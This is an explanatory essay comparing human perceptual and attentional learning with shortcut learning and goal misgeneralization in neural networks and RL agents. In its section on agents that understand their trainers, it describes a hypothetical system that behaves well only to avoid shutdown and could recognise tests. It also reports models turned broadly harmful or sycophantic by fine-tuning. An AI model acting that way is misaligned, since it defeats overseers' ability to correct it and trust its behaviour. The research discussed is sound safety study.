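An ecological psychologist could object to almost all of these comparisons. The Gibsons held that people perceive in order to act, and that they perceive by exploring, which includes moving their eyes, turning their heads and walking around. A person who sees a flat picture for a fraction of a second can't look at it from another side or pick it up. Such experiments may show only how people behave when they have to work like an image classifier.

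Researchers often deliberately limit how much people can explore an image. Geirhos and colleagues showed each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, to limit feedback within the brain and make the comparison with networks fairer. Wolff and colleagues avoided longer displays partly because people would move their eyes several times. They regard this as a step from perception towards visual reasoning, whereas ecological psychologists regard those eye movements as part of perception.

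Chick sexing gives the objection some support, since professionals did much worse with photographs than with live birds, which they can handle. But with artificial objects, Malhotra and colleagues found a similar pattern whether people saw them for 100 milliseconds, one second or three seconds, and three seconds is enough for several eye movements. Many real tasks also use still images, and a radiologist reading an X-ray has to choose features from one, as a network does. Ecological psychologists themselves studied the education of attention with animations of colliding balls, which people could watch but not touch.

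The objection is more serious for explanations of why people prefer shape. People may have learned to rely on it by handling objects and moving around them, since an object's solid form stays the same while the light and the view change. Training a network on separate photographs doesn't provide that experience, even if the photographs are repainted. To test this, researchers would need to compare networks that select their own views with networks that receive the same number of views passively.

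But being able to act would not rule out shortcuts. The CoinRun agent saw the results of its own actions and still didn't learn to go for the coin.

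## Does this explain agents that learn the wrong goal?

The CoinRun agent was trained by reinforcement learning. Such an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its weights so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely. It has no labels to compare its answers with, but if two features of a game always accompany the reward in training, it faces much the same ambiguity as a classifier that has only seen cows on grass.

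### Competent but wrong

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Rohin Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. In training, the agent often had a partner program that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow this partner. (Rohin Shah is not the Shah of the simplicity-bias experiments.)

When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is an ordinary failure of capability. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around every obstacle and collected one penalty after another. It scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. The agent received its past rewards as input, so it had the information to notice that something was wrong.

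Goal misgeneralization also differs from specification gaming, in which an agent scores highly on a badly written reward by doing something the designer didn't want. The sphere agent scored badly on a reward that correctly described the task.

It can be hard to tell which has happened. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative when answering harmless questions, then done the same with harmful ones. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one. Shah and colleagues therefore list it only as a possible example.

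### What happened when the coin moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained the CoinRun agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin, which ends the level. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

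The variety of levels had made the agent good at running and jumping, but the coin had always been at the end of the level. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often, and more random levels helped further. Even with no random levels in training, the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so the coin seems to have had a little influence on its behavior, like the weaker cue in Pavlov's experiments on overshadowing.

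Two per cent is not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. With standard training, the mouse kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of the training levels. When the cheese was usually on a dish instead, placing it off the dish in about 1% of levels was enough to stop the mouse from going to an empty dish.

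Agents can learn the wrong goal partly because pursuing it may lose little reward in training. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the possible reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that training to within 1% of the best possible score can therefore produce such a mouse. But whether it does depends on the learner's inductive bias, so availability might matter here.

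In Keys and Chests, another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent learned to overvalue a means to its reward. It was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner that showed what it was carrying.

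### Yellow gem or red line?

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, seemingly because colour is more salient than shape.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found a more complicated explanation. The program shrank the picture of the maze from 512 to 64 pixels across before showing it to the agent. This made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. In many of the original tests, the agent may have seen only the gem.

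The researchers redrew the objects so that both were always visible, simplified the maze, and trained over 1,000 agents. In the first experiment, 100 agents learned to find a yellow line under conditions that differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and the levels they saw. Most still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green instead of red.

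A digital picture stores separate values for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line by looking mainly at the red values or mainly at the green ones. On a black background, an agent that uses only the red values can't see a green line, so it will go for the yellow gem instead. When the researchers tested a red line against a green one, roughly half the agents chose each. The agents' choices in that test accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they chose the gem over the red line.

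Much of the apparent preference for colour over shape therefore came from an arbitrary choice between red and green. The two-layer network described earlier suggests how that choice could depend on the random starting weights. Suppose the red and green signals are equally strong, but the weights in the red path start at 0.02 and those in the green path at 0.01. The weights in both paths grow at the same proportional rate, so their ratio stays at two to one. Each path's contribution is the product of two weights, so red contributes four times as much as green, or 80% of the output. Another random seed could reverse this. In a one-layer network, such a small initial difference would hardly matter.

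This experiment comes close to testing whether salience affects which goal an agent learns, and it supports the idea that availability matters. But availability depended on the resolution, the background and the random seed, so a trainer could not have predicted the result from a general rule that agents learn colour over shape.

### Blocking in an agent's goals

A rat in Kamin's experiments learned which signals predicted a shock, and an agent learns which features predict reward. If both follow similar rules, goal misgeneralization could be a case of cue competition, in which the agent associates reward mostly with the feature that is more salient or that it learned first.

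Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this more directly. Their agents learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and most then learned to reach a second object. The researchers then gave each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit them.

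Features of the first goal usually kept their value after training on the second, even when they no longer brought reward. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more valuable and the new feature gained much less value than usual, which looks like blocking.

Brown and Young described these changes with a model inspired by the Rescorla-Wagner rule. In its simplest form, the value V of an object is the sum of the values V_i of its features, and the agent goes for the object with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−V)). Gradient ascent on the reward, which increases reward step by step, then changes the value of each feature by

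ΔV_i = η s_i² τ p(1 − p)(1/τ − V)

Here η is the learning rate, s_i sets how quickly the agent learns about feature i, and τ limits how strongly it comes to pursue the goal. Apart from the factor p(1 − p), which is the same for every feature, this is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with salience s_i² and maximum strength 1/τ.

Suppose all features are equally salient and the maximum total value is 1. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 0.5 each. If the agent then trains on a red ring, the red ring already has a value of 0.5 because it is red. The remaining 0.5 is split equally between red and ring.

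| | Red | Cross | Ring | Red cross | Red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on the red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| After training on the red ring | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The rule predicts that the agent will prefer its old goal to the one it has just learned. If the first goal had been a blue cross, ring would have reached 0.5 instead of 0.25.

The full model, which also lets training on one feature change the value of others, fitted the data best. After Brown and Young had fitted it only to agents with one goal, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained on two, which is good evidence for cue competition. But a version that left out the order of training did almost as well, so blocking explains only a small part of the differences between agents. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one seed, and in Ramanauskas and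 Şimşek's experiments the seed could change an agent's preference.

The agents generally followed shape more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' maze agent followed colour. Salience varied between networks, as it did for image classifiers.

### Does the agent have a goal?

An animal's salivation or fear shows what it expects, but an agent's behaviour is harder to interpret. The CoinRun agent seems to have learned two things at once.

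Its network had two outputs, an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's task is more like conditioning, since it involves predicting reward from what is on the screen. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates rose towards the end of the level and that a visible coin had no detectable effect on them.

The researchers then let the agent run through the wall at the end. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed the estimate should have stopped there or turned back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept running to the right. The critic had apparently learned to assign high value to the wall and the actor had learned to move right, although the reward had come only from the coin.

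"The agent wants to reach the end of the level" is therefore a loose description. Shah and colleagues count a goal as any task that the agent performs well, whether or not the network represents that goal internally. Langosco and colleagues calculate how likely it is that a route came from something pursuing a goal rather than from a device following fixed rules. For artificial routes through a grid, the calculation gave a probability of over 99.9% that routes to the goal's former position were goal-directed, and about 7% for routes that mostly wandered at random.

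The calculation becomes impractical in complex games. The definition also requires the agent to earn a low reward, but Langosco and colleagues did not formally specify what counts as low, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. The failures are still real, but these problems mean that cue competition might explain the critic's predictions without explaining the agent's behavior.

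### When the learner chooses its own evidence

In Kamin's experiments, the researcher decided when each signal and shock occurred, but an agent's own actions affect what it sees next. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first the agent chopped so badly that chopping faster always brought more reward. Once it was good enough, it cut down almost every tree and earned nearly nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not regrow once they were all gone, the agent could never recover.

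People can also act in ways that prevent them from learning. In what psychologists call the hot stove effect, one bad experience makes someone avoid something that is usually fine, so they never find out they were wrong. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, showed that selective attention can produce the same effect even when outcomes aren't random.

In one experiment, 101 people played beekeepers. Each hive had one of 16 kinds of cartoon bee, which differed in their legs, wings, antennae and body pattern. A bee was dangerous only if it had two particular features, for instance stripes and two legs. Collecting honey from a friendly hive earned 2 cents, a sting cost 10 cents, and avoiding a hive earned nothing. Some people found out whether a hive was dangerous even when they avoided it, while others found out only when they tried to collect honey.

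Suppose someone is stung by striped bees and starts to look only at the stripes. Half of the striped varieties are dangerous, so a striped bee is worth an average of (2 − 10) / 2 = −4 cents. If they can't tell the striped bees apart, it is sensible to avoid them all, which prevents every sting. But they will never find out that striped bees with six legs are friendly, so they will miss a third of the honey.

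After 64 hives, everyone took a test without feedback. People who had learned about the hives they avoided chose correctly 81.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the second group, who had not. The second group's choices matched a rule based on one feature on 83% of trials, compared with 74% for the first group. Someone using the correct rule would match a one-feature rule on 75% of trials, so random mistakes alone don't explain the second group's result.

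In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) call a stable false belief of this kind a learning trap. In their later experiments, people still fell into the trap despite several changes that should have helped. In *Examining the Relationship Between Selective Attention and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2024) tested 75 people on a version with three features. By the end, 48% were using the correct rule and 21% were using only one of the two features.

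### How attention springs the trap

Both teams used ALCOVE-RL, a version of Kruschke's ALCOVE model adapted to learning from rewards. It estimates the payoff of each action from the new bee's similarity to the bees it has already met. If A is the estimated payoff of approaching and B is that of avoiding, it approaches with probability

e^(φA) / (e^(φA) + e^(φB))

where φ sets how reliably it chooses the better-looking action. After each choice, it compares the payoff with its estimate and adjusts both its estimates and its attention to reduce the error. The action it did not choose produces no error, so the model learns nothing about it.

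Rich and Gureckis ran the model 1,000 times under each of several conditions.

| Feedback | Attention can change | Attention is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| After every choice | quickly reaches the best score | performs poorly, avoiding too many friendly bees |
| Only after approaching | falls into the trap | learns more slowly but comes close to the best score |
| On an equal number of random trials | no lasting bias | not tested |

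Selective attention helped when the model received full feedback and did harm only when the model's choices determined what it could learn. The same amount of feedback spread over random trials prevented the trap, so the amount of feedback was not the problem.

Liu and colleagues fitted the model to each person's choices and found that people whose attention was more lopsided early on were more likely to fall into the trap. This evidence is partly circular, because they inferred attention from the same choices that showed who was trapped. *The role of attentional processes in the emergence and prevention of learning traps* avoids this problem in two experiments with 324 people in total. Eye tracking confirmed that trapped people had narrowed their gaze to one feature. Changing how salient the features were also affected how many people fell into the trap, which is evidence that attention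 helps to cause it. Liu and colleagues also cite a study by Blanco and colleagues in which children spread their attention more widely than adults and fell into the trap less often.

### What the trap predicts for agents

Reinforcement learning agents, like the beekeepers who got no feedback about the hives they avoided, usually learn only from the actions they take. Because of this trap, mistaken avoidance should last longer than mistaken attraction. An agent that runs to the end of a level and finds no coin there can learn from getting less reward than expected. An agent that wrongly treats a whole class of options as harmful may never correct its mistake, even if the training levels contain many counterexamples.

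So the original CoinRun failure was not a learning trap, because the training levels contained no counterexamples for the agent to find, however widely it explored. Placing the coin at random positions added counterexamples and solved most of the problem.

A closer parallel is a training method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested. It looks for levels where the agent earns much less than the best possible reward and gives the agent more practice on them. When the best reward could be calculated exactly, the strongest version of the method worked in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one.

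Usually nobody knows the best possible reward, so the researchers also had the program estimate it from the highest reward the agent had earned on that level. With this estimate, the strongest method did worse than ordinary training in their version of Keys and Chests. Agents rarely earned a high reward by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimate gave no sign that they were missing anything, a problem similar to that of the beekeepers who avoided every striped bee.

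The prediction may be weaker for agents with long training runs. A trapped beekeeper in the 2015 experiment met only 16 friendly hives that looked dangerous under the one-feature rule. If they tried 1% of these, they would probably never discover their mistake. An agent that meets a million such options and tries 1% of them has 10,000 chances to learn. Agents also choose partly at random, especially early in training. The trap should therefore be most serious when exploration stops early or when a single mistake has severe consequences. None of these experiments tested this directly in a deep network.

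### Two readings of what a language model should do

The same ambiguity can arise in text given to language models. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind, ten worked examples of calculating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the model had to ask the user for their values. The examples fit both the rule "ask about anything you don't know" and the rule "ask something before you answer". When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked, "What's 6?"

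In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Cruz, Pona and colleagues studied this in GPT-2, a small early model. They rewarded it for writing a positive continuation of a film review if the prompt had a certain feature, such as a rating above 6 out of 10, and a negative continuation if it didn't. In training, a second feature always appeared together with the first. When the first feature was the rating, the second was the word "review".

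Before reinforcement learning, the researchers measured how easily a simple classifier could read each feature from GPT-2's internal activity. The easier the intended feature was to read compared with the other, the more the trained model relied on it. This is good evidence for the availability explanation because they measured availability in advance.

They also added prompts in which the misleading feature appeared alone. The model handled these well only once they made up 1% of the training prompts in one task, 5% in another, and 50% in a task whose intended feature was hard to read. In most tasks, the model still did not respond reliably to the intended feature when it appeared alone. The model may have memorised the new prompts as a special case.

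Recent work on larger models concerns broader readings. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models on examples of code with hidden security holes. A model could fit these examples by learning to write insecure code, or by becoming an assistant that harms people. The models learned some of the second, and gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. When the requests explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class, the same code did not have this effect. (Inoculation prompting, a way of training models with such explanations, uses the same idea.)

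Models don't always learn the broad reading. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes applying the same insecure-code training to versions of a model saved at different points in its original training. Some versions became more misaligned and others became slightly safer, with the effect changing direction repeatedly from earlier to later versions. The researchers suspect that the internal features supporting one reading or the other can suddenly break down or recover.

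Training data can be ambiguous even when the values it teaches are good. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), which studies when training on some values changes a model's behaviour on others, cites a finding that training on various beneficial values made models more sycophantic. Answers that support a user often please them too, so many training examples may fit both aims.

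The claim that the more available reading generalised has been tested for GPT-2, but for the insecure code it would be a guess unless someone measured how available both readings were before training. These models also learned by imitating examples, without a reward, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

### Agents that understand what the trainer meant

Perceptual learning research explains little about specification gaming. If the reward itself favours the wrong behaviour, an agent that perceives more may just become better at exploiting the reward.

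Perceptual learning also doesn't explain why an agent would value keys for their own sake. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent encountered them more often than it received a reward. That is a problem of assigning credit over a sequence of actions. The key and the chest look different, and there is no sign that the agent confused them.

The most important case this doesn't explain is an agent that knows what its trainer intended and pursues something else. Shah and colleagues imagine two very capable systems that behave identically in training. One tries to do what its designers want, while the other has a different goal and behaves well only because it knows that they would otherwise shut it down. The training data can't separate the two, but the second system has still learned the intended feature, because it understands what the designers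 want well enough to do it throughout training.

The students who judged colliding balls by exit speed did not know that their cue was unreliable, and feedback on the right collisions could teach them. More varied examples might only give the second system more practice at behaving well in front of its trainers. A conflict test could also fail, because a system that recognised the test could give the intended answer.

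## Which training examples make a learner give up the wrong feature?

People who judged mass from collisions between balls stopped relying on exit speed when it was uncorrelated with mass in the practice examples, but not when it was held constant. Placing a few coins at random had a similar effect on the CoinRun agent. In both cases, the trainer changed the examples so that relying on the misleading feature sometimes gave the wrong answer.

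Perceptual learning researchers also recommend showing easily confused things together, ideally ones that differ only in the feature that matters, and varying the features that don't matter. Machine learning researchers use methods similar to all of these, and have measured their effects on networks in much more detail.

### Contrast and variety in human training

Comparison should help people because it makes differences easier to notice. *What you learn is more than what you see* explains the effects of order in the same way. People tend to learn what separates categories when the examples alternate between them, and what members of a category share when its examples come in a row. Alternation therefore works better for categories that look alike. Another possible explanation is that people stop paying attention during a long run of one category. In the eye-tracking experiments of *What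 Is the Mechanism Underlying the Interleaving Effect in Category Induction*, attention did decline during such runs, but the size of the decline didn't predict how well people classified.

In *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity*, Jacoby and Kellman (2026) taught 31 psychology students to recognise ten kinds of skin lesion, including warts and melanomas. On each of 500 trials, students saw lesions of two kinds side by side with a question such as "Which one is Lentigo Maligna Melanoma?" After they chose, the program marked the answer and named both lesions. Before training, the students correctly named 17% of lesions shown one at a time, where guessing would give 10%. After training, they named 73% correctly, and none of the test images had appeared in training.

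The 73% is slightly inflated because the researchers left out three students who had improved too little. They also had no group that learned from single images, so the experiment doesn't show that pairs work better than single images. *Adaptively triggered comparisons enhance perceptual category learning*, a study of face learning, found that comparisons helped people with new examples, but mainly in one test. Marris and colleagues cite some evidence that people learn faces and checkerboard patterns better when they see them together than one after another. Real lesions differ in many ways, so pairing them doesn't isolate the distinctive feature.

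Varying an irrelevant feature can help even very young children learn words. Twomey, Ma and Westermann (2017), in *All the Right Noises*, taught two-year-olds new words for objects on a screen. Some children always saw the objects on a white background, and others saw them on backgrounds of different colours. Only the children who saw varied backgrounds later showed evidence of remembering the words.

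According to *The Effects of Stimulus Variability on the Perceptual Learning of Speech*, people learn speech sounds better when they hear several speakers, but variation in the feature they are trying to learn seems to hold them back.

### What a pair of pictures does to the weights

A computer can make cleaner pairs of pictures than those found in nature. It can cut a bird out of a photograph and paste it onto another background, so that only the background changes. Machine learning researchers call the edited picture a counterfactual because it shows how the scene would have looked if one thing had been different.

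Suppose a one-layer network classifies pictures of birds using a shape cue with weight w_s and a background cue with weight w_b. Each cue is +1 if it indicates a waterbird and −1 if it indicates a landbird, and the right answer always matches the shape. If the network sees only a waterbird on water, its error is 1 − w_s − w_b. This is zero for any two weights that add up to 1, including a shape weight of 0 and a background weight of 1.

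Now add the same waterbird on land, still labelled as a waterbird. The two squared errors add up to

(1 − w_s − w_b)² + (1 − w_s + w_b)² = 2(1 − w_s)² + 2w_b²

This is zero only if the shape weight is 1 and the background weight is 0. The pair has the same effect as a penalty on using the background.

A psychologist would more naturally contrast a waterbird with a landbird, both on water. The answer then changes while the background stays the same, but the squared errors add up to exactly the same formula as for the previous pair. Either pair includes one bird on an unusual background, and that counterexample makes the network give up the background as a cue. Contrast, variety and broken correlations therefore have much the same effect in this network. Their effects may differ for people, who might need to see two things together to discover the feature at all.

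Engineers can also train a network directly for consistency. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) adds a penalty whenever the network's predictions for the original and edited pictures differ.

### Waterbirds and the worst-off group

Editing isn't the only option if the data already contain some counterexamples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to study this case. They pasted 95% of the waterbirds onto oceans or lakes and 95% of the landbirds onto forests. The 4,795 training pictures fall into four groups:

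| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule based only on the background would be right for 95% of these pictures but wrong for every bird in the two small groups. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the network's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

The simplest remedy is balancing, in which the training program shows each group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues went further with group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pictures. Group DRO looks for the weights w that minimise

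max_g (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f_w(x_i), y_i)

where the sum covers the n_g pictures in group g. The formula takes the average loss in each group and keeps only the largest. Suppose the loss is 0.05 in the two large groups, 1.5 for landbirds on water and 2.0 for waterbirds on land. The ordinary average is only 0.13, because the 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1% of the data. The group DRO loss is 2.0.

The program gives each group an importance that rises quickly while the group's loss is high, and multiplies the weight change from each picture by the importance of that picture's group. Once the worst-off group improves, another group can become the most important.

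| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Balanced groups | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Balancing, which shows the learner each group equally often, achieved most of the gain here. But on a task of judging whether two sentences contradict each other, its accuracy on the worst group was slightly lower than ordinary training's (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%. Balancing doesn't correct for some groups being harder to learn than others.

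These gains depended on preventing the networks from memorising. A large network can memorise 56 birds, and the loss for their group then falls to almost zero even if the network still uses the background for every other bird. When the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, group DRO with standard settings reached 41.1% accuracy in the worst group, no better than ordinary training. It reached 86.7% with a much stronger penalty on large weights, which stopped the network from fitting every picture.

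The share of counterexamples a trainer needs varies widely. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels had a large effect. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found that language model agents trained by reinforcement learning to use tools largely stopped relying on superficial cues in the prompt only when the correlation between cue and task fell below about 80%.

The counterexamples must also be typical of the cases the network will process later. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within Waterbirds' minority group between training and testing, and the worst-group accuracy of most methods dropped noticeably.

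### When there are no counterexamples

Group DRO can't give more weight to a group with no training examples. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, removed both small groups from the Waterbirds training set and tried to replace the missing variety by editing images.

Researchers used a coarse grid to mark where the bird was in 287 pictures, then trained a small network to find the birds in the rest. Another network filled in the hole left by cutting out each bird. During training, the program kept pasting birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds, so the background no longer predicted the bird.

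| Worst-group accuracy | With the small groups | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Ordinary training with heavy random distortions | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Earlier editing method that needs exact outlines of the birds | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Random background swapping | over 92% | 92.2% |

The distortions changed colours and blended pictures together. Without the small groups, these distortions made the network worse. As with speech sounds, variety seems to help when it affects the feature the learner should ignore. The new pictures didn't have to look realistic, since filling the holes with a picture's average colour made the result only about two percentage points worse.

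Group DRO did worse here than in the original experiments, even when the small groups were present. One likely reason is that Roder and Schweighofer decided when to stop training by overall accuracy, to avoid using any information about backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on a separate set of pictures, which requires group labels for that set too.

Large pre-trained models don't automatically solve the problem. CLIP, which learned from images with captions, scored 31.5% in the worst group without training on Waterbirds. Qwen3-VL scored 70.6% when told to ignore the background and much less without that instruction. Further training can make such models more robust. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy above 90% for models that first learned to ignore backgrounds and then trained on pictures in which the background always matched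 the bird.

### Missing, or learned and ignored?

A network that relies on the background to classify birds may never have learned to recognise the birds themselves, or it may have learned to but given that information too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested which was true by putting the birds on a plain grey background (*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, 2022).

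| Training pictures in which the background matched the bird | Worst-group accuracy, land and water backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background could tell the birds apart when the background was removed. It had learned the intended feature, but backgrounds, when present, had more influence on its predictions.

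If so, the trainer can keep most of the network unchanged. The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features from earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced this layer with one trained on a small set of pictures with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

The new layer still needs counterexamples to learn from. When Roder and Schweighofer retrained the last layer without any, worst-group accuracy was only 15.1%.

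Kirichenko and colleagues also returned to the pictures with a handwritten digit above a car or truck, from which networks had seemed to learn only the digit. When the digit matched the vehicle in 99% of training pictures, a new last layer could distinguish cars from trucks almost as well as a network trained without the digits, but it could not when the digit always matched. A few counterexamples may therefore be enough for a network to develop a feature, even if they are too few to make the network rely on it.

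The Waterbirds networks had an advantage because they had already learned to classify ordinary photographs. Alavi trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four added shortcuts, such as a coloured border, each of which indicated the correct animal in 95% of pictures. Retraining the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of only 19.0%, whereas retraining the whole network on edited pictures gave 71.3%. The shortcuts were wrong independently of one another, so all four would be wrong in only about six pictures per million. The training set had 8,000 pictures, and the network could classify almost all of them without using the animal. On a version of Waterbirds with a pre-trained network, retraining only the last layer reached 95.7%.

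### The same dispute about people

Researchers have a similar disagreement about what changes when people get better at a visual task with practice. *Asymmetric stimulus representations bias visual perceptual learning* describes two hypotheses. Under retuning, practice changes how sensory neurons respond, and so changes the representation. Under reweighting, the neurons respond as before, but the brain changes how much weight it gives each one when making a decision.

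In 2005, Petrov, Dosher and Lu turned reweighting into a neural network model that learns by adjusting the weights on perceptual features it already has. Retraining a classifier's last layer is mathematically very similar, since it also keeps the features fixed and changes only a weighted sum. The fixed part is usually the early visual cortex in the human debate, while in a deep network it includes every layer but the last.

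Jacoby and Kellman also asked their students to rate how similar pairs of lesions looked, on a scale from 1 to 9. After training, the average rating rose from 5.57 to 6.23 for lesions of the same kind and fell from 4.24 to 3.97 for lesions of different kinds. Jacoby and Kellman consider this a real change in perception, but compatible with reweighting. The ratings can't settle the dispute because, if similarity depends on weighted features, as in the ALCOVE model, new weights will change how similar the same two lesions look.

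Brain recordings suggest that the two hypotheses may not be separate, because a change in how the brain reads its sensory signals could also alter the signals themselves. *Specific expertise from diffuse feedback* found that learning increased the firing of neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area, and attributed the increase to feedback from higher areas.

### Which layers are at fault

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained networks on clean pictures, in which a feature such as the background did not predict the label, and on skewed pictures, in which it nearly always matched the label. They let two networks share some blocks of layers during training to estimate how much each block contributed to the extra errors that came from training on skewed pictures.

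Earlier blocks mostly encoded the shortcut and deeper ones mostly "forgot" the intended feature, so no single block was responsible. The last layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting in pre-trained networks with the strongest skew.

This only appears to contradict Kirichenko and colleagues, because "forgetting" has a special meaning here. The last layer's share is the part of the extra error that disappears if only the last layer learns from clean pictures. For that part to disappear, the earlier layers must still supply the intended feature, so "ignoring" would be a better word.

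Retraining only the last layer can remove much of the error a shortcut causes, but it doesn't remove the shortcut completely. On Waterbirds, one standard network had an error rate of 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training. The last layer accounted for 67% of the increase, so retraining it on clean pictures would lower the error rate to about 7.4%, still more than three times the rate after fully clean training. The remaining increase is harder to repair, and most of it came from the block just before the last layer.

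Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, also found that last-layer retraining on medical data could help the worst group but left the network susceptible to shortcuts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) found that group DRO, which can change every layer, usually corrected networks better. But it often needed several hundred passes through the data instead of a few, and it could reduce accuracy in the larger groups.

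### Someone has to know the shortcut

Nearly all these methods rely on a person who suspects a particular feature. Group DRO needs a label for the background of every training picture, and last-layer retraining needs a smaller set with such labels. Background swapping needs no counterexamples, but someone must first decide that the background is irrelevant. (Some methods instead look for likely counterexamples by giving less weight to easy pictures.)

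The group labels needn't be perfect. In the blond hair task, the shortcut was gender, since few of the men in the photographs were blond. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender labels with labels for lipstick and four unrelated features, such as glasses. Group DRO still reached 78.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 86.7% using the gender labels and 37.8% for training without group DRO.

Alavi tried to automate the search. His program compares pictures that are difficult for a network with pictures it classifies confidently, and uses a language model to propose what distinguishes them. On Waterbirds, it correctly proposed the background. Worst-group accuracy reached 93.5% when the program could use the exact background swaps that come with the dataset, but 80.0% when it had to generate its own edits, only about six points better than ordinary training. Across the datasets he checked,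 only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed the automatic checks had changed the kind of background.

Faulty edits can also reduce accuracy. In a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut, Alavi randomised the background but, in some edits, deliberately replaced the bird with the wrong kind and kept the old label. When 5% of the edits had this fault, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

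Even correct edits can make a network worse on some pictures, because the shortcut they remove may have been offsetting another. Zhiheng Li and colleagues named this the Whac-a-Mole effect in 2023. Alavi explains it with a sum in which each feature adds its strength if it points to the right answer and subtracts it if it doesn't, and the network is right if the total is above zero. In a made-up example, the bird has a strength of 3, the background 4 and the watermark 3.5. If only the watermark points to the wrong answer, the total is 3.5, but removing the background lowers it to −0.5 and the network gets the picture wrong.

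| Picture | Total before | Total after randomising the background |
|---|---|---|
| Only the background misleads | 3 − 4 + 3.5 = 2.5 | 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 |
| Only the watermark misleads | 3 + 4 − 3.5 = 3.5 | 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 |
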